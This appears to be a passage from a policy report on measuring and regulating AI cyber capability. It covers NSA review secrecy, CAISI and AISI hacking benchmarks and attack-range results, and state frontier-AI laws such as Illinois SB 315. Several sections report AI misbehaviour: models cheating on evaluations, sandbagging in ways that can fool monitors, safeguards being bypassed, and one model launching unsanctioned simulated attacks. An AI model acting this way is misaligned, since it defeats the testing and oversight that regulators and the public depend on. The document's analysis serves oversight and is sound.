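Some members of Congress want to make the NSA's review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. They would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The bill would also extend the review to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with mandatory review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre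 Drinker (2026).

### Should the threshold be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the test secret. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the tasks include unrepaired flaws in real software, publishing them would also give attackers a list of targets. Developers could also use published tasks to train a model to score well, so that they could advertise its skill, or to fail, so that they could avoid a month's delay.

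Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether it is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly. Officials could raise it for a company they favour and lower it for one they dislike, and rivals could not tell. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The Federation of American Scientists worries about honest mistakes, because no outside body with the right expertise checks the NSA's work. Ropes & Gray observes that developers abroad would have to submit their models to an American intelligence agency, and that their own governments may regard this as a security risk.

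The case for secrecy is strong for the test questions but much weaker for the rest of the scheme. Examiners often keep questions secret while publishing the syllabus and the pass standard. The NSA could announce, for example, that a model is covered if it can break into a fully updated operating system without human help, without revealing which flaws it uses to test this. A developer trying to stay just below the threshold would learn something from the announcement, but participating developers may already receive assessments of their own models. Publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners seems even less likely to help a hacker.

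The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which federally funded research centres with security clearances would act as third-party assessors and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take some time and money, but the centres already work for the Department of Defense and do not depend on AI developers for funding. They could catch errors without exposing the tests. The threshold would remain classified, so a state or foreign legislature still could not copy it into its own law.

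## How US and UK government testers measure offensive cyber capability

The NSA keeps its cyber benchmark secret, but the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI) and a British government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), publish scores from hacking tests. Both give a model hacking tasks in a simulated environment, let it work without human help, and record how far it gets. A legislature that wanted a public, capability-based cyber trigger would probably start from tests like these.

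### CAISI's mandate and agreements

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, according to its parent agency, NIST. The centre's work is partly about competition with China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI also assesses how widely people have adopted foreign AI and what vulnerabilities that might bring. Slides from NIST (2026) list CAISI's five focus areas, which include tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None is specifically about people using American models to hack, although secure deployment might include it.

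In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that it will evaluate their models for cybersecurity risks before release. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that the agreements build on earlier partnerships and followed a renegotiation to match Commerce Department directives. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

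The cyber scores that CAISI has published since September 2025 come from evaluations of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The scores show fairly clearly how far the Chinese models trail the American ones, but they are less useful for judging whether any particular American model is dangerous.

### CAISI's cyber scores

The first of these evaluations compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in cyber and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and gave scores for the earlier models on two cyber benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. CVE-Bench uses publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, while Cybench uses "capture-the-flag" challenges from hacking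 competitions, in which the model has to break into something to retrieve a hidden string of text.

| Benchmark | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Opus 4: 66.7%; GPT-5: 65.6%; gpt-oss: 42.2% | Kimi K2 Thinking: 50.5%; DeepSeek V3.1: 36.7%; R1-0528: 36.0%; R1: 26.7% |
| Cybench | GPT-5: 73.5%; gpt-oss: 49.5%; Opus 4: 46.9% | Kimi K2 Thinking: 40.0%; DeepSeek V3.1: 40.0%; R1-0528: 35.5%; R1: 16.7% |
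| CTF-Archive-Diamond | GPT-5.5: 71%; Opus 4.6: 46%; GPT-5.4 mini: 32% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 32% (estimate) |
| ExploitBench | Strongest models: complete exploits for 20 of 41 flaws on average | Kimi K3: 32% overall, no complete exploits; GLM-5.2: 24% overall |

Model rankings depend on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 are about one point apart on CVE-Bench but almost 27 points apart on Cybench. A rule covering every model that scored above 50 percent would include both Opus 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking if it used CVE-Bench, but neither if it used Cybench. A drafter's choice of benchmark could therefore matter as much as the choice of cutoff score.

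The third row comes from CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model a capability level, θ, and each task a difficulty level, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fits all the levels together using results from many models, and can then estimate how a model would have done on tasks it never attempted.

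The same method produces an overall capability scale. On CAISI's cyber charts, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, the stronger one has about a 91 percent chance. The scale only compares models with each other, and CAISI marks no point on it where a model becomes dangerous. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months rests on a similar scale. That scale combines cyber with four other fields, including mathematics, so the eight-month gap does not reflect hacking ability alone.

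In its assessment that summer, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on ExploitBench and capture-the-flag problems. The ExploitBench scores in the table come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which evaluated Moonshot's next model. Carnegie Mellon University built the benchmark around 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It gives the model a known flaw and credits partial progress toward a working exploit. Kimi K3 could therefore score 32 percent without completing any exploit that let it run its own code on the target.

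ExploitBench also does not test whether a model can find a flaw. The definition in Biden's order covers "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", so a high score would be evidence only of exploitation.

### AISI's single-skill tasks

AISI sorts its shorter tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI paper, describes a set of 96 tasks, 70 of which are used for comparisons over time. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. The tasks cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities, breaking into websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

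Scores have risen at every level. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice tasks. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed half of them on average, and AISI had tested the first model able to complete an expert task. Four months later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

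Each task in this set tests one skill in a small, self-contained setting. A real intruder has to combine many such skills over days, and can fail by lacking just one of them. A model capable of automated attacks would probably score high on the separate tasks, but high scores do not show that a model can combine the skills.

### The length of task a model can finish

AISI also expresses results as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a stated reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It runs each model on the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

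The minutes refer to how long a task takes a person. A model with a 16-minute horizon may finish a 16-minute task in far less time, and it can sometimes complete much longer tasks, but less reliably. The same model has a longer horizon under a lower reliability standard. AISI's December 2025 report used a 50 percent standard and put the horizon of the best mid-2025 models above an hour.

AISI plots the horizons of successive leading models and fits an exponential curve to them. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, an eight-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and a 4.7-month one by about 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.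 Data from METR, a US nonprofit that measures AI on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the February trend. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warns against treating the curve as a forecast.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range that AISI built to test whether a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in from outside.

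| Model and date of report | Complete attacks | Average steps finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | None | 16 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

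By the time of the Kimi K3 evaluation, four publicly released closed-weight models (their developers keep the weights private) had completed The Last Ones. The two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol performed best on AISI's July charts, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

AISI's later work has focused on how models behave. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The Last Ones instead measures whether a model succeeds when told to attack. As of late November, AISI's list of publications included no newer scores on its cyber ranges.

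### What three completions in ten attempts show

In the April results, Mythos Preview carried out the whole 32-step attack three times without a person choosing the next step. AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" after gaining access to the network.

Three completions in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's true completion rate. If the attempts are independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent for three in ten, and from about 26 to 88 percent for six in ten. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the move from three to six could partly be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement.

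The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of those. The seven unfinished attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps each. An intruder who gets that far into a real company might already be able to steal something valuable. But the average is hard to interpret because, as TechInformed points out, later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

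Predicting what would happen in a defended network is much harder. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also included a workable route through the network, which a real company's network may not have.

Even a small chance of detection at each of the 32 steps could greatly reduce a model's chance of success. Suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each step. The chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19 percent. A model that would otherwise succeed 30 percent of the time would then succeed about 6 percent of the time. With a 2 percent chance of detection at each step, it would succeed about 16 percent of the time. These detection rates are invented, and real ones would vary from step to step, but the calculation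 shows that modest differences in the detection rate, which has not been measured, can substantially change the model's chance of success.

Retries raise an attacker's chance of success. At a 30 percent success rate, five independent attempts have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a full-length run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, and a criminal might think that cheap even if a stronger model cost several times more. An attacker could also try many companies, or have a skilled person step in when the model gets stuck. Repeated attempts against one well-run network would not be independent, though, because the first failure might lead the defenders to close the route.

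The range also does not measure damage. The three completions justify concern about poorly defended organisations, but they neither establish nor rule out that Mythos could cause a billion dollars of damage.

### Budgets, safeguards and full marks

The score also depends on how many tokens, the short pieces of words that AI models read and write, the tester lets a model use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons and up to 100 million on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100 million limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt under the 2.5 million cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap.

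Test results also depend on the software around the model. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one leading model, and the success rate on its development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up needed about 13 percent as many tokens to reach a 25 percent success rate. Testers with ordinary tools may therefore understate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

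Comparing CAISI's 71 percent for GPT-5.5 with AISI's 73 percent for Mythos Preview reveals almost nothing about which model is better at hacking, because the tests used different tasks and token budgets. CAISI used capture-the-flag challenges with a budget of one million "weighted" tokens, a unit of its own. AISI used other tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens.

In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the testers switched off the safeguards that the American closed-weight models have in their public versions, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Testing without safeguards suits a capability-based trigger like Biden's, which covered a model whether or not it refused requests. For an outcome-based trigger, such testing probably overstates the immediate danger from an ordinary user, but perhaps not from a skilled one.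 By December 2025, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, using methods that worked across a range of malicious requests.

Safeguards offer less protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A capability that one company can restrict today may be available for download within a year, and no developer could then withdraw it.

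AISI's shorter tasks are also getting too easy for the best models. Only six would take a human eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the small token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, which would also make the tests more realistic.

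A high score can also overstate a model's capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that models sometimes break a test's rules to get an answer, so AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. CAISI has found that solutions can leak into the test environment.

### Could a law use these scores?

Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have published a cyber score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release or falls under a duty. AISI says its trend data do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. No rule in force appears to make coverage depend on either body's results. The June 2026 order uses the NSA's benchmark, and SB 53 leaves developers to set their own thresholds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre draws on AISI's findings in its advice to businesses.

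A legislature could set its own threshold, for example by covering any model that completes The Last Ones in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true completion rate of 30 percent would fall below that threshold in about 38 percent of such tests, and one with a true rate of 15 percent would reach it in about 18 percent. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30, the law would almost never cover the weaker model by mistake, and the test would cost about $8,500 at $85 a run. Random error is therefore cheap to reduce, except for models whose true rate is very close to the threshold.

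If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon that looks exceptional when a bill is introduced will be well behind the frontier a year later. A fixed threshold makes sense if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, including downloadable ones, but less sense if legislators want to single out the few strongest models. Legislators would also have to decide when to test. AISI's results for Mythos changed between two versions of the model, and a single test of the early version could have missed the later version's success on Cooling Tower.

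Some developers would also want a low score, as they might on the NSA's benchmark. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when instructed to, and there is evidence that they can do it subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. As of December 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. A government tester would need enough access to look for deliberate underperformance, and enough time to try better tools when a result seemed suspiciously weak.

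These problems make a fixed benchmark score poorly suited to a statute. A law could more sensibly name a testing body and let it replace tasks as models master them. The law would still need to require testers to publish the token budget, tools, safeguards and number of attempts, since a score is hard to interpret without them. A result such as 3 in 10 on an undefended network seems enough to justify examining a model more closely, but it is weak grounds for automatically blocking a release, at least until testers have measured the same models against actively defended networks.

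## An attack by an unsupervised model: Illinois and other states

California, New York and Illinois share a definition under which a cyberattack counts if a model carries it out without meaningful human supervision and the damage is catastrophic. State laws on frontier AI do not rely on hacking scores like CAISI's or AISI's. The Illinois governor signed SB 315, the latest of the three laws, on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its definition of catastrophic risk as consistent with the two earlier laws, so most of what follows about the Illinois definition applies to all three.

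### The definition as a formula

The text that both chambers passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, joins several conditions into one definition. With a letter for each condition, the definition is:

**Catastrophic risk = F AND H AND S AND (W OR A OR E) AND NOT X**

- F: the risk is foreseeable and material.
- H: the developer's building, storing, using or releasing the model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
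- S: the harm arises from a single incident.
- W: in that incident, the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A: the model does harm without supervision, in one of the ways set out below.
- E: the model evades the control of its developer or user.
- X: one of the exclusions applies, such as the one for publicly accessible information.

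W is the assistance limb and A is the autonomy limb, which has a formula of its own:

**A = U AND (C OR K)**

U means the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. C means its conduct is a cyberattack. K means its conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

C appears nowhere else in the definition, and it only matters when U is also true. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write malicious code that locks thousands of companies out of their computers and does $3 billion of damage. If gang members choose the targets and approve each step, U is false, so A is false. The model has not helped with a listed weapon or evaded anyone's control, so W and E are false too, and the risk of such an attack is not a catastrophic risk. Calling the attack extortion makes no difference, because K also depends on U. If the gang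 instead gives the model one instruction and leaves it running for a week, U is probably true and the risk counts, even though the damage and the gang's intentions are the same.

A supervised attack could still meet the definition by another route. If the gang aimed the model at one company and the model went on to attack others against its instructions, the model would be evading its user's control. A lawyer might also argue that any model that hacks for a criminal despite its developer's safeguards has evaded the developer's control. That reading would bring many human-directed attacks back into the definition, but it fits the text poorly, because the text requires the model to do the evading. When someone tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the person is the one evading control. The weapons route could apply if a model helped hackers release nerve agent from a military store.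 It is doubtful whether that route would cover an attack on an ordinary chemical plant, since industrial chemicals are not obviously a "weapon".

Summaries of the law tend to leave this unclear. MultiState lists "assistance with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks" among the harms that the three laws address, which a reader could easily take to include help for human hackers. Digital Policy Alert says SB 315 requires developers to identify and mitigate the cybersecurity risks of their systems, a much broader duty than the act imposes.

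SB 315 defines fifteen terms but not "cyberattack". As in California, an unsupervised cyberattack need not be a crime. For example, a utility might let an AI agent attack its network as a test, and the agent might black out a city without leaving the systems it had permission to test. Because the utility consented, there may be no crime, but a court could still call the test a cyberattack. Unlike California's act, the Illinois act has no legislative findings, so a court would have less evidence of what the legislature was worried about. In measuring the size of an attack, Illinois does not count a fall in the value of a victim's shares as property damage.

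### The framework and the incident reports

Illinois places the main duties on large frontier developers, which it identifies by the same $500 million revenue test as California. From January 1, 2027, they must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. From January 1, 2028, they must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework. Like California's, it must cover their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they protect unreleased model weights. A developer would struggle to defend a framework that ignored cyberattacks by unsupervised models, but could probably leave out the help models give human hackers and still comply.

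As in California, large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. These assessments follow the developer's framework, but in 2027 a developer will have only a California framework, not an Illinois one.

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York has the same deadline, while California allows 15 days. If there is imminent danger, the deadline is 24 hours, the same as in California.

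The deadline is strict, but few cyberattacks would trigger it. An incident qualifies if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or if someone dies or suffers bodily injury because of stolen weights or a loss of control. It also qualifies if a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a company on its own and did $50 million of damage without hurting anyone, the incident would probably not qualify. The theft of a model's weights probably wouldn't either, unless someone was hurt as a result.

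The public will also learn little from the reports, which are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The agency will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year, starting by January 1, 2029.

### What an auditor could check about cyber

JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) calls the act a landmark. The act's most distinctive part is its annual independent audit. MultiState reports that advocates also sought audits in the California and New York laws but did not get them. From 2028, each large developer must hire a third-party auditor that has no financial interest in the developer and has access to experts in frontier model safety. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must report whether the developer has substantially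 complied with the section of the act that contains the framework and audit duties.

An auditor can check more about cyber risk when the developer's framework is specific. If a developer promises to run ten attack attempts on a simulated network before each release, and to add safeguards to any model that completes the attack three times, the auditor can count the attempts in the logs, see which tools and token budget the model had, and confirm that the safeguards were in place on the release date. If the developer promises only "appropriate cyber testing", the auditor has almost nothing to check. An auditor could also compare the company's public statements about its model's hacking ability with its internal results, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is in the same section. The security of unreleased weights can also be checked if the framework describes actual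 practices.

The auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's cyber threshold is sensible. The act sets no threshold, so a developer could choose one that no current model would reach and still pass its audit. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit does not have to cover late reports of cyberattacks. The auditor can still check that the framework describes how the developer identifies incidents.

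Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and details of hacking tests could easily qualify on all three grounds. It can also forbid auditors from taking notes or removing documents. These restrictions make sense for working exploits, but the public will probably learn whether a company followed its cyber procedures and little about the results.

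The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under it.

### Frontier bills in other states

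Other states besides Illinois also followed California. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as states with similar bills. It finds that the Massachusetts bill reproduces California's text, while most of the others add their own provisions.

| Bill | Cyber wording | Harm threshold | Status |
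|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | Law from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3261 (House version: HB 4705) | Same as SB 315 | Same as SB 315 | Introduced; not enacted by August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | None in the harm definition; covers unsupervised conduct that would be a crime | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | Introduced; not enacted by August 2026 |
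| Michigan HB 4668 | Cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | In committee since September 2025 |
| Utah HB 286 | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, in a different word order | Same as SB 315 | Filed in the House, March 6, 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Same as SB 315 | Same as SB 315 | Postponed indefinitely, April 17, 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | California's text | Same as SB 315 | Introduced |
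| Louisiana SB 474 | Adds cyberattacks on critical infrastructure after a theft of weights | None for such an attack | Introduced, with a planned start in 2027 |

The Nebraska Legislature's *LB1083* (2026) copies the same three routes almost exactly, but replaces "theft by false pretense" with "theft by deception". LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) records that the bill failed in April.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) has an autonomy provision that covers "engaging in a cyberattack, or conduct that, if committed by an individual, would constitute" one of the listed crimes. It puts the phrase about human oversight, which begins with "without", at the very end. A lawyer could argue that the phrase qualifies only the crimes, so that a model that carried out a cyberattack under close supervision would meet the definition. The comma before the phrase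 and the bill's obvious borrowing from California make this reading unlikely. The bill also drops the requirement that help with a weapon be "expert-level", which broadens the assistance provision but doesn't change how the bill treats cyberattacks. Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists the bill as filed in the House, with its last action on March 6.

#### Michigan covers human attackers

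The largest departure is the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which Representative Lightner introduced in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill covers cyberattacks separately from unsupervised conduct, whether the model attacks alone or helps a person to attack. The $3 billion attack that the gang supervised at every step would therefore fall within the Michigan definition, subject to a further condition. Harm inflicted by an "intervening individual" counts only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely for that person to inflict it.

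This condition has much the same effect as the exclusion for public information in Illinois. A developer could argue that the gang would have done just as well with free hacking tools, and a prosecutor's best answer would be evidence of what the model added. The model's contribution is harder to prove than whether anyone was supervising it, but it is closer to the reason for regulating the developer.

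The bill is narrower in other respects. It requires more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the developer's work must "result in" the harm, while Illinois requires only a material contribution. It covers developers that spend at least $5 million on computing power for one model and at least $100 million for all their models within twelve months.

Michigan's bill would also require more disclosure about hacking. Every 90 days, a developer would have to publish the conclusions of its risk assessments. If its position had changed, it would also have to assess each type of critical risk separately, using whichever of its models, released or not, would be most dangerous without safeguards. Cyberattack is one of those types, so a company could not cover it only in a general statement about catastrophic risk. Auditors would have to identify any part of the company's protocol that was too unclear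 to check, such as a promise of "appropriate cyber testing" with no further detail. BillTrack50's *MI HB4668* (2025) shows the bill in committee since September 18, 2025.

#### Two other Illinois bills

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, SB 3261, keeps the shared definition but attaches a much stronger duty to it. A large developer could not use or deploy a frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The definition's omission of human-directed attacks would matter more under this bill than under SB 315, because the definition would help decide which models a company could release. The bill also copies California's findings on AI-enabled hacking, so it has the same mismatch between what the legislature fears and what the definition covers. It improves on SB 315's treatment of cyber risk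 in one way, by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses its definition of "critical harms" for nearly the opposite purpose, to limit developers' liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for such harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, so a broad definition favours developers. The definition does not mention cyberattack, but an unsupervised attack would usually qualify as conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. The developer could then be immune from liability for that attack, while ordinary liability law would still apply to an attack that a person directed. The narrow autonomy wording lightens a developer's duties under SB 315 but would leave the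 developer more exposed to liability under SB 3444.

The bill mentions cyber risk only as an example. Under one of its alternative ways to comply, a developer could give a federal agency access to its models for evaluations "such as an assessment of cyber and biological risks". Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists SB 315 among the measures enacted by August 3, but does not list either of these two bills.

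#### Louisiana, Tennessee and the rest

A bill in the Louisiana Legislature, apparently the one that LegiPlex's *Tennessee 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists as SB 474, includes cyberattacks in its definition of a critical safety incident. The theft of a model's weights would count if it led to death, bodily injury or "a cyberattack against critical infrastructure". The bill's list of critical infrastructure reflects the state's economy and includes refineries, ports, pipelines and petrochemical plants. The bill sets no minimum amount of damage for this kind of incident and no test of human oversight, so a developer would have to file a report if a thief used its stolen model to shut down a refinery for an hour. SB 315 would probably not require a report in that case. The Louisiana clause applies only when the weights are stolen, so it would not cover an attack by someone who paid for access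 to the model.

Tennessee's bill got further than most. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records that it passed the House and reached the Senate on April 20, 2026. StateScoop reported that legislators had significantly narrowed it after input from the White House. A Minnesota bill on "critical harm", described in track.mn's *HF4532*, would let injured people sue, which none of the three enacted laws allows. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* also lists frontier bills in Virginia and Vermont.

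### Why states copy the definition

MultiState reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The states would create a national rule by passing the same law one after another, whereas usually Congress sets the rule and the states add to it or fill the gaps. A developer releases the same model in every state, so it would much rather write one framework than fifty. Legislators also benefit, because a definition that companies already work with in California is hard to attack as unworkable.

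Advocates also carry the text from state to state. The Nebraska Legislature's record of the hearing on LB 1083 lists a representative of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, among the bill's supporters, along with the state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and Mothers Against Media Addiction. It lists no opponents. The coalition is broad for a bill about catastrophic risk, probably because the bill also dealt with chatbots and children. SB 3261 and the Utah and Tennessee bills also combine the two subjects.

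Business groups disagree about whether the result is uniform. NetChoice, a trade group, objected that a similar state bill, SB 2171, would contribute to an "unsustainable patchwork". Engine, a group that represents startups, accepts in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois now share a template. But it complains that a template suited to the largest developers will also affect the small companies that build on their models.

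Both groups have a point, because the three laws describe an unsupervised cyberattack in almost the same words but differ on how quickly a developer must report one and whether an auditor must check the developer's work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that four measures recur across state bills and international approaches: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. States that share a measure can still apply it to different cyber risks. Illinois and Michigan would both require a risk assessment, but only Michigan's would have to cover help that a model gives human hackers.

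Copying has also been more common among bills than among laws, with only three states on the list of enacted laws by September 2026.

### Is the shared definition too narrow?

Industry critics say the definition is too broad. Mann (2026, *TN HB 1898*) wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association that the Tennessee bill relied on "outdated and overly broad" constructs of catastrophic risk. This is hard to accept for cyberattacks, which count only if they are both unsupervised and catastrophic. The objection is stronger against the phrase "foreseeable and material", which gives developers little guidance on how unlikely a disaster must be before they can ignore the risk.

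The argument that the shared definition is too narrow rests mainly on a comparison with Michigan's bill. Criminals and foreign governments already attack networks, and a model that makes them more effective is dangerous whether or not they supervise it. The shared definition reflects this reasoning for biological weapons, where it covers a model that only helps a person.

Leaving out supervised attacks altogether seems a mistake, and each state that copies the definition repeats it. There are some reasons to treat cyber differently from weapons. Much of the knowledge is public, the same skills serve defenders, and a clause on assistance could seem to cover any model that helps programmers fix bugs. Police can also arrest a human attacker, whereas if a model acts unsupervised, its developer is one of the few parties a state can hold to account. But drafters could have met most of these concerns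 with limits they already used. They could have required "expert-level" help, as they did for weapons, and the harm threshold and the exclusion for public information would also have applied.

Unless Congress preempts state law, a single large state with Michigan's wording could change what companies test across the country. Once a developer had assessed how its models could help human hackers to comply with that state's law, it would gain little by leaving the results out of its reports in other states.

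Illinois could start with the yearly report that its emergency management agency must produce from 2029. The report can recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of catastrophic risk, which California's yearly review does not cover. The act also lets developers comply by following a federal rule that the agency considers equivalent, but only if that rule requires independent audits. Illinois could therefore accept a national standard without giving up audits, its main addition to the template.

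## Help with a cyber weapon: the House FRONTIER Act

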